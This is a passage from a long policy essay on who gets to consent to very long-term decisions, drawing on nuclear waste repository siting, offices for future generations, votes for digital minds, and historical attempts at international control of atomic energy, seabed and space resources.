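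Three treaties about different problems can't show which of their features mattered. Two comparisons may provide better evidence, and researchers wouldn't have to wait until 2050 to make them. The first concerns the EU's new charge on the carbon emitted in making imports such as steel. Many developing countries oppose the charge. Researchers could compare countries that sell a lot of steel to Europe with similar countries that don't. If the exporters adopt carbon prices sooner, and keep them after an opposition party wins power, trade penalties can bind later governments even when the promise is expensive. The second comparison is between countries with and without independent committees. Researchers could measure how far investment in clean industry falls in each group when a party that wants repeal takes the lead in the polls. If it falls much less in the countries with committees, investors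 believe that the committees make promises harder to break.

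## Whether local consent settles very long decisions: nuclear waste sites

A nuclear waste site puts most of the burden on one place, whereas a carbon tax spreads its cost over a whole country. Spent fuel from power stations stays dangerous for hundreds of thousands of years. Most countries with large amounts of it plan to seal it in a deep geological repository, a set of tunnels several hundred metres down in stable rock. A town that agrees to host one also commits everyone who will live there later. Governments have differed mainly in how much power they give local people to refuse a site.

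| Country | Start of search | Who could refuse | Main votes | Years to an agreed site | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1982 | The state, unless Congress overrode it | 2002: House 306–117 and Senate 60–39 against Nevada | None after 44 | Talks with new volunteer states |
| Finland | 1983 | The municipality | 2000: Eurajoki council 20–7; 2001: parliament 159–3 | 18 | Licensed to operate |
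| Sweden | 1992 | The municipality, with a narrow exception | 2020: Östhammar council 38–7 | 30 | Under construction since 2025 |
| Canada | 2010 | The town and the First Nation | 2024: both hosts agreed | 14 | Under federal review |
| Germany | 2017 (restart) | Nobody locally | None yet | None after 9 | Site due by 2050 |

### Overriding Nevada

The US Nuclear Waste Policy Act of 1982 provided for a scientific search for two nuclear waste disposal sites. The Department of Energy was to start taking spent fuel from power companies by 31 January 1998. By 1987 it had narrowed the search for the first site to Texas, Washington state and Nevada, but that year Congress told it to study only Yucca Mountain, in the Nevada desert. The Speaker of the House came from Texas and the majority leader from Washington state, while Nevada had two of the House's 435 members.

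President George W. Bush approved the Yucca Mountain site in 2002. Nevada's governor vetoed it, and Congress overrode him. By 2010 Nevada had more power, because its senator Harry Reid was Senate majority leader. The Obama administration abandoned the project that year for "policy not technical reasons", according to a House committee memo reprinted in Hill Heat's *Nuclear Spent Fuel Policy* (2026). A court later made the nuclear regulator finish its technical review, which found in 2015 that the repository could be expected to protect the public for a million years. But the Energy Department still lacked water rights that Nevada had refused to grant, and about 300 formal objections remain unresolved.

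The department spent nearly $15 billion on Yucca Mountain, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Yucca Mountain Is Dead. Except It Isn't* (2026), but the site has never held any fuel. It is still the only permanent repository site designated in American law. Hill Heat adds that taxpayers have paid power companies $12.2 billion in damages for the missed deadline and may owe another $44 billion.

The US government is now asking for volunteers. The Department of Energy's *Nuclear Lifecycle Innovation Campuses Contenders Announced* (2026) reports 28 applications from 26 states to host campuses that would combine waste disposal with fuel plants and perhaps reactors and data centres. The department says a campus could attract up to $50 billion of investment and create nearly 25,000 jobs. It signed non-binding agreements with five states in July (Natter 2026, *Nuclear Waste Could Be Headed to Five States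 in New US Plan*) and an agreement with a sixth in September. Utah, Tennessee and Oklahoma have since moved on to drafting host agreements (Patel 2026, *DOE Advances Utah, Tennessee, and Oklahoma to Host-Agreement Talks*). The governors of Tennessee and Oklahoma leave office in January, so their successors will have to decide whether to continue.

### Four searches that began differently

Finland's government set a timetable for nuclear waste disposal in 1983, and a law of 1987 gave any proposed host municipality an absolute veto. Posiva, a company owned by the power producers, investigated four municipalities and chose Eurajoki, which already had reactors on the island of Olkiluoto. The municipal council agreed to host the site in January 2000, and parliament approved the project the next year with three votes against.

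On 22 October 2026, Posiva received the first operating licence for any spent fuel repository, 22 years after construction began (eNCA 2026, *Finland grants licence for world's first nuclear waste repository*). Posiva can't start operating until the regulator makes a final inspection, and has given no start date (World Nuclear News 2026, *Posiva given go-ahead to operate Finnish used fuel repository*). It expects to bury fuel until the 2120s and then close the tunnels, after which the state takes over responsibility.

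Sweden's nuclear waste company, SKB, met protests when it drilled test holes in the 1980s, so in 1992 it wrote to every municipality asking for volunteers to host a repository. Storuman and Malå, which had no nuclear industry, let SKB carry out studies and then rejected the project in referendums. SKB then turned to places that already had nuclear plants, and two finalists, Östhammar and Oskarshamn, were willing. It chose Östhammar in 2009 because the rock was better. The government approved the repository in 2022, and work began in January 2025, according to Joule Post's *Finland Licensed the World's First Deep Geological Repository in October 2026* (2026). Swedish law lets the government override a municipal veto if the project is vital and no other place is suitable, but it never had to use this power.

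Canada's Nuclear Waste Management Organization (NWMO) began looking for volunteers in 2010, and 22 communities came forward. The NWMO said it would build only if both a municipality and the Indigenous people of the area agreed. In 2024 it chose a site between the township of Ignace and the Wabigoon Lake Ojibway Nation, in northwestern Ontario. About 640 people voted in Ignace's poll, 77% of them in favour. The First Nation's members also voted yes, but their leaders said this meant only that they were willing to go on to detailed studies. The other finalist, South Bruce, had voted yes by 51% to 49%.

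In Germany, the state of Lower Saxony picked the salt dome at Gorleben in 1977, which led to decades of protest. A 2017 law restarted the search with the whole country under consideration. The federal parliament will make the final choice, and the host can't refuse. The NBG, which oversees the process, reserves six of its 18 seats for citizens from a randomly selected pool. The law aimed for a site by 2031. The date is now 2050, though the search company ruled out five of the 16 states in October (ntv 2026, *Gebiete für Atommüll-Endlager deutlich eingegrenzt*). The NBG can't end the delay itself, but it wants the next version of the law to contain binding milestones (Deutscher Bundestag 2026, *Endlagersuche*).

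### How a standard reaches a million years

Plutonium-239, one of the main hazards in spent fuel, loses half its radioactivity every 24,100 years. About 75% of it is left after 10,000 years, and about 0.1% after 241,000. Neptunium-237 takes 2.1 million years to decay by half, so roughly 72% of it remains after a million. The danger to people on the surface may grow for a long time before it falls, because water can't carry radioactive material out until the containers corrode.

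In 1992 Congress told the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to base its standard for Yucca Mountain on advice from the National Academy of Sciences. A panel of the academy reported in 1995 that the highest radiation doses might come tens or hundreds of thousands of years later, and that the geology was stable enough to make estimates for about a million years. The EPA still applied its standard for only 10,000 years, arguing that longer forecasts were too uncertain. Nevada and environmental groups sued, and in 2004 a federal appeals court struck down the 10,000-year limit because it contradicted the academy's advice. The court was enforcing an instruction that Congress could have repealed, and did not find that people a million years from now have a right to protection.

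The EPA's 2008 rule limits the radiation a person living near the site may receive to 15 millirem a year for the first 10,000 years, and to 100 millirem a year from then until the millionth year. Americans get about 300 millirem a year from natural sources. The agency defended the higher limit on the grounds that uncertainty grows over time and that 100 millirem is a common limit for public exposure today. But uncertainty about a harm is not in itself a reason to permit more of it, and the rule permits almost seven times as much exposure for later generations.

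The rule also has to assume how those people will live, including that they will eat what residents of a nearby valley eat today and drink two litres of local well water a day. Engineers then run computer models thousands of times with different climates, earthquakes and corrosion rates. Nobody can check the whole forecast, but engineers can check parts of the models against the rock. If groundwater is very old, for example, it has probably moved very little. The NWMO has found such water at the Canadian site, though from limited sampling (NetNewsLedger 2026, *NWMO cites ancient groundwater at Revell site as regulators continue review*).

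### Sealing it or keeping a way back

If the forecast turns out wrong, later generations may want to get the waste out. Germany already has this problem at Asse, a former salt mine where the authorities put about 126,000 drums of lower-level radioactive waste between 1967 and 1978. Water is leaking in, and a 2013 law requires the drums to be removed, which will take decades and cost billions of euros. Later generations might also want the spent fuel for its uranium and plutonium, or know a better way to treat it. Keeping waste retrievable lets them decide what to do with it, instead of leaving that decision to the people who buried it.

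The argument against preserving this choice is that open tunnels need pumps, guards and money, and give thieves a route to plutonium. A war or an economic collapse could leave a repository half open with nobody looking after it. Deep burial is attractive mainly because it should still work if every institution above it fails, and each year of easy access delays that protection.

Most governments have compromised. American rules require operators to keep the waste retrievable for 50 years after burial begins, and French law requires at least a century of reversibility. Germany wants containers that people could still dig up 500 years after closure, which preserves some choice without leaving the tunnels open.

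A slow schedule also limits the damage from early mistakes. Posiva plans to bury at most 60 canisters a year, so burying all 3,300 will take at least 55 years. It must review the safety of the whole scheme within ten years of getting its licence. If the review went badly, most of the fuel would still be above ground. Governments could take the same approach in space by opening a few asteroids to mining at a time instead of allocating all of them at once.

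### Does consent explain the successes?

Finland, Sweden and Canada gave local people a real power to refuse a nuclear waste site, and all three have an agreed site. The United States and Germany gave no such power and have no agreed site. If consent made no difference and three of the five countries were going to agree on a site anyway, there would still be a one-in-ten chance that those three would be the ones with local vetoes.

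Other countries weaken the pattern. Voters in the Swiss canton of Nidwalden twice rejected a repository, so the Swiss parliament abolished the cantons' veto, and in 2022 the waste agency chose a site elsewhere. France has also chosen a site without giving the host municipality a veto. Britain has asked for volunteers since 2008 and still has no site. Of the eight countries, three of the four with a local veto have a site, compared with two of the four without. These are too few cases to separate the effect of consent from the other differences between places such as Finland and Nevada.

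Existing nuclear jobs are one alternative explanation. Both Nordic hosts had reactors, and the two Swedish municipalities that volunteered but had no reactors voted no. In Finland, surveys before the choice found that most residents would accept the waste in both candidate municipalities with reactors, but in neither of the two without. Ignace has no nuclear plant, though, so such jobs are not essential. They probably affect which places volunteer more than whether any place does.

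Trust in regulators may matter more than local consent. Finland's radiation authority and its outside experts have spent over 250 person-years on the repository project since 2000, according to Xinhua's *Finnish regulator backs operating license for world's 1st spent nuclear fuel repository* (2026). Nevadans, by contrast, had lived beside nuclear weapons tests whose dangers the government played down, and then Congress cancelled the comparison with sites in other states. But trust is hard to treat as an alternative to consent, since people may trust a regulator partly because they can still say no.

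Geology explains little of the American failure, since Congress stopped funding the project even though the regulator's own review was favourable. It did influence the choice in Sweden, where SKB had two willing hosts and could pick the one with the better rock.

Payments have had very different effects. In 1993 the economists Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee asked residents of a Swiss village whether they would accept a proposed repository there, and about 51% said yes. When the researchers added an offer of thousands of francs a year for each resident, support fell to 25%. Some people seem to have been willing to accept the repository as a civic duty but not in return for what looked like a bribe. Nevada could have received $10 million a year, later rising to $20 million, but only if it gave up its right to object.

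Money worked better where the host could refuse it. Sweden's nuclear companies promised the two finalist towns investments worth about 2 billion kronor, and three quarters went to Oskarshamn, the town that did not get the repository. This made it easier for both towns to judge the project on its merits. Ignace gets C$170 million over about 80 years under its agreement, and the NWMO is also building a C$50 million centre there (World Nuclear News 2026, *NWMO reveals design for Centre of Expertise*). The American campuses also rely on money to attract hosts, and the promise of new reactors is already weakening political resistance to waste (Portuondo 2026, *Why some Republicans want to bring nuclear waste home*). A poor town's consent is still doubtful if it has no other way to pay for a clinic.

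A local veto may help mainly by limiting the time and money lost when a site fails. SKB lost a few years in Storuman and Malå, whereas the US government overrode its host state, kept spending, and lost decades and $15 billion.

### Who counts as local

The right to refuse a site has to belong to a particular body, and local and regional governments can disagree. Nye County, which contains Yucca Mountain, has generally supported the project that the state of Nevada fought. In Britain in 2013, two borough councils in Cumbria voted to continue a search for a site, but the county council above them voted to stop it. Either decision could have claimed local consent, depending on which level of council counted as local.

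Canada has the sharpest current dispute. The repository would be 43 kilometres from Ignace (EHN, *Canada plans long-term nuclear waste site in small Ontario town*) and about 55 from the city of Dryden, which is not a host and had no vote. In its *Socioeconomic Impact Statement* (2026), Dryden says its 42-acute-bed hospital and other services support a region of more than 22,000 people. It expects newcomers to push up rents and fill the hospital, and concludes that without compensation the project would leave its residents worse off. It wants funding on the same scale per person as Ignace. In October its council decided to ask the federal government not to fast-track the repository (nuclear-news 2026, *Canada*).

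One Dryden resident made a more basic objection in a comment published on the Impact Assessment Agency of Canada's *Deep Geological Repository (DGR) for Canada's Used Nuclear Fuel Project*. The resident asked why Ignace got the vote when Dryden is downstream of the site and Ignace is upstream. The all-affected principle favours Dryden. The NWMO could have drawn the boundary by watershed instead of township, but then it might have had no willing host.

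Indigenous consent has a firmer basis in principle than in law. A 2021 act commits Canada to the UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, which calls for "free, prior, and informed consent". In October 2026 the Federal Court of Appeal rejected the Kebaowek First Nation's challenge to a separate site for low-level waste. According to nuclear-news, the court held that the act guides future laws but doesn't make the declaration's standards part of existing ones. Wabigoon Lake had a veto because the NWMO chose to offer it one.

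### Consent for people not yet born

Twenty-seven councillors voted in Eurajoki, but if a generation lasts 30 years, about 33,000 generations will live during the million years that the American standard covers. None of those future people can consent to the decision, and those living in Eurajoki in 50,000 years may have no connection to today's residents, so the local council has no better claim to speak for them than the parliament in Helsinki does.

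One reply is that the waste already exists. Leaving it in pools and steel casks is also a decision on behalf of later people, and a worse one if they lose the ability to guard it. Before his community's vote, Wabigoon Lake's chief, Clayton Wetelainen, called the waste a national problem "that has been handed down to generations", according to *Opposition to potential nuclear waste storage site in northwestern Ontario mounts*. Future people would probably prefer a well-built repository to an abandoned storage yard. Madison's argument about debt applies here, because the living pass on a burden but also pay to reduce it.

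The reply is much weaker for waste that nobody has produced yet. A country that has solved its disposal problem will find it easier to build reactors, and this link is explicit in the American campuses. By accepting a site, the host town therefore helps decide how much waste there will be, while the benefits go mostly to people alive now.

Local consent therefore can't justify the long-term risk, and the better procedures didn't rely on it to do so. In Finland, a repository needed both the local council's approval and a separate finding by the radiation authority that it was safe. The council decided whether its residents would accept the traffic, stigma and construction, while the safety standard protected later generations. Whether someone should also speak for those generations is a question about offices for future generations.

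The same division would work for a town asked to host a spaceport or an enormous AI data centre. Its residents could refuse the noise and the demand for water, but they shouldn't be able to sell an exemption from rules that protect everyone else.

### A veto when there is no locality

Local vetoes work for nuclear waste partly because a country needs only one willing host. Suppose 22 communities volunteer, as in Canada, and each has an independent 10% chance of eventually agreeing. The chance that at least one agrees is about 90%. But no one community or country can accept the risk of building a superintelligence, or of dividing up the galaxies, on behalf of everyone else. If each of 195 countries had a veto and an independent 95% chance of agreeing, the chance that all of them agreed would be about one in 22,000.

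A universal veto would therefore amount to a ban. A ban may be right for a step that could kill everyone, since a person who refuses to be put at risk of death has a stronger claim than one who wants a larger share of space. But if the same veto applied to dividing space, any one government could hold out indefinitely for a better offer.

A narrower right would let each community refuse only for itself. A country could decline to let AI systems judge its citizens or run its police, while other countries went ahead. Sweden's municipalities used their vetoes this way, keeping the waste out of their own ground without stopping anyone else from taking it. Such a right could work for many decisions about AI inside a country's borders. But it would not protect against a superintelligence that escaped control abroad, because a country that had refused to build one would be in as much danger as the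 country that built it.

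## Who speaks for future people and others without a vote

Eurajoki's councillors could vote on a waste repository, but nobody could ask the people who will live above it in 50,000 years. Barrett and Schmidt (2022), in *Longtermist political philosophy*, cite a conservative estimate of 100 trillion future people, or about 10,000 for each person alive today. The number is far higher if people might settle other stars or live as software. None of these future people can vote, lobby or buy anything now, and neither can animals or, under present law, digital minds. Foreigners can speak for themselves, but they have no vote when one country decides for everyone.

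### Strong offices and weak ones

Several countries have appointed someone to speak for future people. Israel's parliament created a Commission for Future Generations in 2001, headed by Shlomo Shoham, a legal adviser to a parliamentary committee. In every field except foreign policy, he could demand information and delay a bill while he wrote an opinion on its long-term effects, according to *Institutional Innovations for Future Generations* (Averchenkova, Hickey and colleagues, 2026). A power to delay can amount to a veto when a budget has to pass by a fixed date. The World Future Council (2016) reports that the commission could also initiate bills.

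The Knesset abolished the commissioner's post after one parliamentary term. FDSD, a think tank on democracy and sustainability, reports that members objected to its cost and its authority to interfere. One complained that the commission had not separated facts from "determining morally what is good and what is bad". That was a reasonable worry. A commissioner can warn that a bill will drain an aquifer in forty years, but voters elect legislators to make judgements such as whether cheaper food today is worth that loss.

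Hungary created an ombudsman for future generations in 2007, and parliament chose the first, Sándor Fülöp, in 2008. He could investigate complaints, suspend some decisions and go to court. In 2011 a new governing majority reduced the office to a deputy of the general human rights ombudsman. But the new constitution it adopted required the state and citizens to preserve natural resources for future generations. In 2018 the Constitutional Court relied on that clause to strike down a law that would have let people drill wells without a permit.

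Finland's Committee for the Future has existed since 1993. Its members sit in parliament, so voters can remove them. Once a term the government sends it a report on long-term issues, and the committee responds, but it does not handle ordinary bills. Averchenkova and colleagues count 19 parliamentary bodies of this general kind, 15 of them still active, and find that they have failed to win binding powers. Finland's committee may have survived partly because it can't block decisions. But the two offices that lost their powers don't prove that strong offices can't last, because Hungary's new majority weakened many other checks on government in the same years.

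### A motorway in Wales

Wales's Well-being of Future Generations Act of 2015 sets seven long-term goals for public bodies and lets a commissioner review how they pursue them. A body that rejects the commissioner's recommendations has to publish its reasons, but the commissioner can't overrule it. The first commissioner's budget peaked at £1.8 million, roughly 60p for each person in Wales.

Her best-known success concerned a planned £1.4 billion motorway around Newport. She argued that it was incompatible with the Act and that the money would do more good if spent on public transport, since a quarter of Welsh families had no access to a car. The first minister cancelled the road in 2019 and confirmed that the Act had been instrumental in the decision.

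The issue returned after the election of May 2026. The new government ruled out the old route (Nation.Cymru, *Welsh Government to examine options for third Menai crossing*), but in October it announced an 18-month study of other road improvements (Nation.Cymru, *Third Menai crossing plans revived as ministers announce study*, 2026). The current commissioner, Derek Walker, urged ministers not to "take Wales backwards" (Price, *Future Generations Commissioner issues warning to Welsh Government over M4 plans*, 2026). Labour, which had cancelled the road, now wants one and has been criticised for it (Groves, *Welsh Labour criticised over calls for M4 relief road*, 2026). A commuter who sits in traffic every morning might call this democracy working, but it also means that the commissioner's office can protect future people only while present politicians are willing to listen.

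*Fit for the Future?* (2026), a review by the Welsh parliament's Equality and Social Justice Committee, found that the Act had achieved mixed results and that few people knew about it. Sceptics complained of the Act's "lack of teeth". The committee wants the government to consider letting the commissioner take public bodies to court, which would bring Wales closer to the original Hungarian model. It also suggests that parliament, instead of ministers, should appoint and pay the commissioner. Accounting rules currently prevent the commissioner's office from saving up money for formal reviews.

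The UN General Assembly adopted a non-binding Declaration on Future Generations in September 2024. The declaration noted a proposal for a special envoy and scheduled a review for the Assembly session that begins in 2028. Jamaica and the Netherlands now lead a group of supportive governments, and a county in California has endorsed the declaration and plans to appoint its own representative. Averchenkova and colleagues also cite a survey in six countries that found over 75% support for institutions of this kind, though people may be less supportive when such an institution objects to a particular road.

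### Future Design

Asking some people to speak for the future might change a group's decision without any new law. Researchers in Japan have tested this in a programme called Future Design. In *Negotiating with the Future* (2017), Yoshio Kamijo and colleagues had groups of three play a game in sequence, with each group representing a generation. The first group chose either 3,600 yen or 2,700 yen to share among its members. Whenever a group took the larger sum, both amounts offered to the next group fell by 900 yen. Five groups would get 9,000 yen in total if they all took the larger sum, and 13,500 yen if they all took the smaller.

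Only 28% of ordinary groups chose the smaller, sustainable sum, compared with 60% of groups in which one member was told to represent later generations.

This is a large difference, but persuasion may explain little of it. Suppose each member of an ordinary group of three has a 35% chance of favouring the sustainable sum, independently of the others. A majority will then favour it about 28% of the time. If one member always favours it, only one of the other two has to agree, and the chance rises to about 58%. A single reliable vote could therefore explain nearly the whole effect, even if the representative changed nobody's mind. The groups talked before deciding, so this is only a rough model. Still, one commissioner facing a whole parliament has much less weight than one member of a group of three.

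Mostafa Shahrier, Koji Kotani and Tatsuyoshi Saijo found that, in a similar game in Bangladesh, people in Dhaka made fewer sustainable choices than villagers. The city groups made more sustainable choices when every member first imagined belonging to the next generation, said what they would want from the present generation, and then decided as themselves. This is better evidence that taking the role can change people's minds, because the result doesn't rely on one person's vote.

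The Japanese town of Yahaba has used the method for real planning since 2015. Some residents imagined living there in 2060 and proposed policies from that perspective, then negotiated with groups representing the present. Keishiro Hara and colleagues reported that more than half of the agreed measures came from the groups representing 2060. This is encouraging, but no one will know for decades whether the residents of 2060 approve of the measures.

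### Interests nobody can check

In the laboratory, everyone knew that later groups wanted money, but a commissioner for future people doesn't know what those people will want. Voters can complain when a politician misjudges them, while future people can't complain about a commissioner's misjudgments until it is too late.

Future Generations Wales' *Future Generations Annual Report 2025-2026* (2026), from the commissioner's office, opens with a foreword by "Ameerah", an invented ten-year-old living in 2050. She thanks today's Wales for its difficult choices: "Because you were bold, the air is clean." The device is harmless, but an invented child always holds the views her inventor gives her. Supporters of a motorway could invent another child who was grateful for the road. The commissioner has since called for a pause on all AI data centres in Wales (Future Generations Wales, *Future Generations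 Commissioner calls for pause on all AI data centres*). A real child in 2050 might be glad of that pause, or might need a medicine that AI would have discovered.

More information wouldn't remove the difficulty, because today's decisions affect what later people will value. Suppose a country can either keep its countryside or cover it with computers that run virtual worlds. People who grow up among meadows would rate the first future 9 out of 10 and the second 3, while people who grow up in the virtual worlds would give the opposite scores. The country's descendants will approve of whichever future it chooses, so their approval can't help it decide.

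Defenders of proxies can reply that some interests hardly depend on culture. Averchenkova and colleagues mention clean air, food and water, and assume that future people will also value security and self-determination. A proxy who kept to this list would rarely have to guess what future people want. But the list doesn't settle who should own a star system, and digital minds don't need food or air.

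Giving proxies votes would also make the power to choose them very valuable. If 100 trillion future people counted equally with the living, everyone alive today would together have about 0.01% of the votes, and whoever chose the proxies would rule. Even a tenth of the seats in a parliament could decide most close votes. Ministers choose the Welsh commissioner, and in Mbessa, a traditional kingdom in Cameroon, the king created a commission for future generations whose chair selects the members. Some scholars would involve citizens chosen by lot instead. Such citizens know no more about the year 2500 than ministers do, but a party would find it harder to choose people who agree with it.

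### Parents, constitutions and open options

Parents could be given extra votes to cast on behalf of their children, which would avoid the need to appoint anyone. The demographer Paul Demeny suggested this in 1986, and members of the German parliament have proposed it more than once. If 40 of 100 voters each got one extra vote for a child, parents' share of the vote would rise from 40% to 57%. Most parents care how their children will live in fifty years. But they might use the extra votes to vote for lower taxes now, and nobody would be voting on behalf of the people alive in 300 years.

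Constitutional limits can protect future people without a spokesperson. A court can enforce a ban on draining an aquifer without knowing what future people will believe. This works only while courts are independent and governments obey them. Limits also bind the people they are meant to protect, who may find them foolish. Jefferson objected to the dead governing the living, and his objection applies even if the dead meant well.

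Keeping options open assumes less about future people than any of the other approaches. It assumes that they will want to make choices, but not which ones. For example, a temporary ban on claiming other star systems makes sense whether our descendants prefer wilderness or cities. But delay has drawbacks for people alive now, and some options, such as creating minds in order to torture them, don't deserve protection.

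Combining constitutional limits with an independent office could avoid some of the weaknesses. The constitution could name a few irreversible steps, such as launching probes to other stars or giving an AI system permanent control of an army. The office could delay those steps and challenge them in court, but would have no power over ordinary bills. Shoham's authority covered so much that he could antagonize almost every committee in the Knesset. An office that intervened only a few times a decade would have fewer enemies, but those enemies might be more powerful.

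### Foreigners and animals

Foreigners can speak for themselves, so they need a hearing more than a guardian. Members of the World Trade Organization already have to notify one another of many planned product standards and take comments into account. Congress could likewise announce its plans and consider comments from abroad before deciding what a superintelligence obeys. It could also publish its reasons for rejecting objections, as Welsh public bodies must. This would give foreigners much less influence than a vote, but Congress could do it without waiting for a treaty. Governments would probably send most of the comments, so people living under dictatorships might still need a world assembly chosen by lot.

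Animals can't argue their case, but people can study their behaviour and signs of stress, so a proxy's claims about them are easier to check than claims about the year 2500. From 1992 the Swiss canton of Zurich employed a lawyer to represent animals in cruelty cases. In 2010 about 70% of Swiss voters rejected a plan to extend this nationwide, and Zurich's post ended soon afterwards. Britain's Animal Sentience Committee, created under a 2022 law, has a milder power to report on whether ministers have properly considered animals' welfare. Ministers must reply within three months.

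### Votes for sale by the copy

Digital minds could speak for themselves, but because their developers train them, their statements about their own interests are weaker evidence than a person's. Even if some of them clearly deserved a say, giving each one a vote could wreck elections. Goldstein and Salib point out that human voters are costly to raise and that parents have little control over their children's politics. AI systems are cheap to copy and their makers can adjust their preferences, so whoever bought the most computing power would get the most votes.

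Suppose it costs $10 to run a copy for long enough to register and vote. In a country with 50 million human voters, someone could outvote all of them for a little over $500 million. Leaders would then have little reason to provide public goods, and a rich minority could buy enough votes to repeal any law that taxed it.

Goldstein and Salib suggest denying votes to AI systems that merely serve a particular person or company, because their votes would duplicate their principal's. This would stop the crudest form of vote-buying, but a company could still release a million systems that formally served nobody and shared its politics. The philosopher James Mill made a similar argument in 1820 to justify denying women the vote, claiming that their fathers' or husbands' interests included their own. If an obedient AI can suffer while doing what it is told, it might likewise have interests that its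 owner ignores. Denying it a vote would be easier to defend if the law protected it in some other way.

Another of their remedies is to cap the total share of votes that AI systems have. With a 20% cap, a billion AI voters and 50 million human voters, each AI's vote would count for one eightieth of a human's, and AI systems could never outvote a united humanity. But a company could still gain influence within the cap by making more copies of its AI. If it made 600 million of the billion, it would control 12% of the national vote. If humans split 52 to 48, the company could reverse the result by siding with the minority, even if every other AI voted with the human majority.

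They also cite the US Senate as an example of voting rules that protect a minority from a majority. One extension would be to have separate chambers for humans and AI systems, and require both to approve a law. Creating more AI voters would then win no seats in the human chamber. But either chamber could block change, which would favour whichever side the existing law favoured. If AI systems began as property, the human chamber could keep them as property by not approving a change in the law.

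The law could deal with copying more directly by limiting it, or by requiring new AI systems to vary randomly in their politics. If a coin toss decided which of two parties each of ten million new voters supported, one party would typically gain a lead of only about 3,000 votes. Inspectors would have to check that the variation was random, and somebody would have to decide which opinions to include. Goldstein and Salib also mention installing basic liberal values in new systems. Schools try to do something similar with children, but a designed mind might find the lesson harder to reject than a child does.

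The most promising remedy is to put some matters beyond ordinary lawmaking, as the US Bill of Rights does. A ban on torturing digital minds would protect a billion copies as well as it protects one, and would give their maker no extra power. The protected rights would have to be ones that nobody could exploit by making copies. A guaranteed income for every copy, for instance, would let whoever copied fastest exhaust public funds. Human voting rights could also be put beyond ordinary lawmaking.

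Goldstein and Salib expect all sides to prefer rules against buying votes if buying them would be costly, have an uncertain outcome and probably destroy the benefits of democracy. Agreement should therefore be easiest before anyone owns a large population of AI voters. But permanently denying AI systems the vote could become an injustice if researchers later showed that these systems had experiences. It would be safer for that rule to expire unless legislators renewed it, and for the ban on cruelty to continue by default.

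### Which institution copes best

Postponing irreversible decisions is the best of the main proposals for people not yet born, because it depends least on guesses about what they will value. Elected governments would have to enforce the delay, and citizens' assemblies could advise them on it, perhaps with some members speaking for future people, as in Yahaba. International bodies are better at hearing foreigners, but weighting countries' votes by population brings back the copying problem, and fixed national voting shares solve it only for a while.

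Markets are the worst at representing future people and animals, because neither can bid. AI representatives could speak for those who can't speak for themselves. A model could play a million different future people, for example, and answer questions as each of them. But its developer would influence all of their answers, and the real people wouldn't exist yet to correct them.

A ban on cruelty shouldn't wait for the larger decisions, because delay doesn't help an animal or a digital mind that is already suffering.

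## Whether the powerful would obey, and in time

A ban on cruelty to digital minds would protect nobody if the companies that ran them ignored it. Since 1945 governments have tried to put atomic energy, deep-seabed metals and space resources under international control. Each time, a few countries had most of the relevant technology, as is now the case with AI.

### The Baruch Plan

In 1946 the United States, the only country with atomic bombs, offered to give them up. That March, the government had published the Acheson–Lilienthal report, which concluded that inspectors alone could not stop countries from making bombs in secret. In June the American negotiator Bernard Baruch took a plan based on the report to the UN. The plan would have created an International Atomic Development Authority to own and control every dangerous part of the nuclear fuel cycle, including uranium mines and enrichment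 plants, according to Carnegie Endowment (2005). Baruch added penalties for violators that no member of the Security Council could veto, according to a history from Y-12, an American nuclear weapons plant.

The two sides disagreed about who should go first. The United States wanted to keep its bombs until the controls were working. If that plan had broken down halfway, the Soviet Union would have opened its mines to foreigners while the United States still had bombs. The Soviet Union wanted to ban and destroy the bombs before setting up controls, which would have left the United States with no bombs and no way to check on Soviet factories if the process had stopped halfway.

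American officials never considered compromising on the order in which steps would be taken, according to OSTI's *International Control*, a US government history. They feared Soviet troops in Europe, and the Soviet Union would not give up its veto. On 30 December 1946, the UN's Atomic Energy Commission approved the main principles by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, according to a newspaper report in Columbia Journalism School's *1946*. The principles were never put into effect, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

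So neither broad support nor the American nuclear monopoly could make a great power comply. An agreement on AI might avoid the dispute over who goes first by having both sides take small steps together. Suppose the United States and China, with about 75% and 15% of the computing power in the largest AI supercomputers, each put a tenth of their original chips under joint control every month. If the agreement broke down after three months, they would have 52.5% and 10.5% left, the same five-to-one ratio as before. The negotiators of 1946 couldn't do this with bombs because the Soviet Union had none.

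### The deep seabed

Potato-sized lumps of nickel, cobalt, copper and manganese lie on the floor of the Pacific, far outside any country's waters. The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea declared such resources the "common heritage of mankind" and put an International Seabed Authority in charge of them. A company that wanted to mine had to survey enough seabed for two mines and divide it into two parts of equal value. The Authority would then choose one part to keep for developing countries or for its own mining company, the Enterprise. The convention also limited production and could require miners to sell their technology to the Enterprise.

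The United States voted against the convention, and Britain and West Germany refused to sign it. By late 1993 enough countries had ratified it to bring it into force, but almost all of them were developing countries with no means of mining the deep sea. A new agreement in 1994 therefore dropped the production limits and the compulsory sale of technology. It also let small groups of major consumers or investors block decisions in the Authority's council. Most rich countries then joined, but the US Senate never approved either text.

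The United States has since begun to act alone. An executive order of April 2025 told officials to speed up licences under a 1980 law that lets the United States license mining in international waters, according to Mondaq's *Deep Sea Mining in 2026*. In January the government merged exploration and mining permits into a single review, according to S&P Global's *US finalizes rule to fast-track deepsea mining in international waters* (2026). The Metals Company has applied to mine 25,160 square kilometres, an area about the size of Vermont, and expects a decision by the end of March 2027. S&P Global also reports that the Authority's roughly 170 member countries are still arguing about oversight and royalties.

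The rules for sharing the proceeds of deep seabed mining lasted for decades while no one was mining commercially. The United States had never issued a permit for commercial mining, but Greenberg Traurig's *NOAA Finalizes Changes to Deep Seabed Mining Regulations* attributes this largely to missing technology and poor economics, which kept demand low. A treaty that divided the galaxies equally might have a similar history. Countries without rockets would ratify it while those with rockets waited for better terms, and the strongest might leave as soon as a claim became profitable.

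### Owning what you mine in space

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bars countries from appropriating outer space by claiming sovereignty or "by any other means", but leaves it unclear whether a company may own what it digs up there. The Moon Agreement of 1979 would have settled this by making the resources a common heritage and requiring an international system for sharing them once mining was about to become feasible. Fewer than 20 countries belong to it, and the United States, Russia and China do not.

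National laws have filled the gap. In 2015 Congress let Americans own and sell whatever they extract in space, but said this was not a claim of sovereignty. Luxembourg, the United Arab Emirates and Japan passed similar laws. The Artemis Accords, an American-led set of principles from 2020, hold that extraction is not in itself appropriation, and about 60 countries had signed them by early 2026. Saudi Arabia signed the accords in 2022 and then withdrew from the Moon Agreement.

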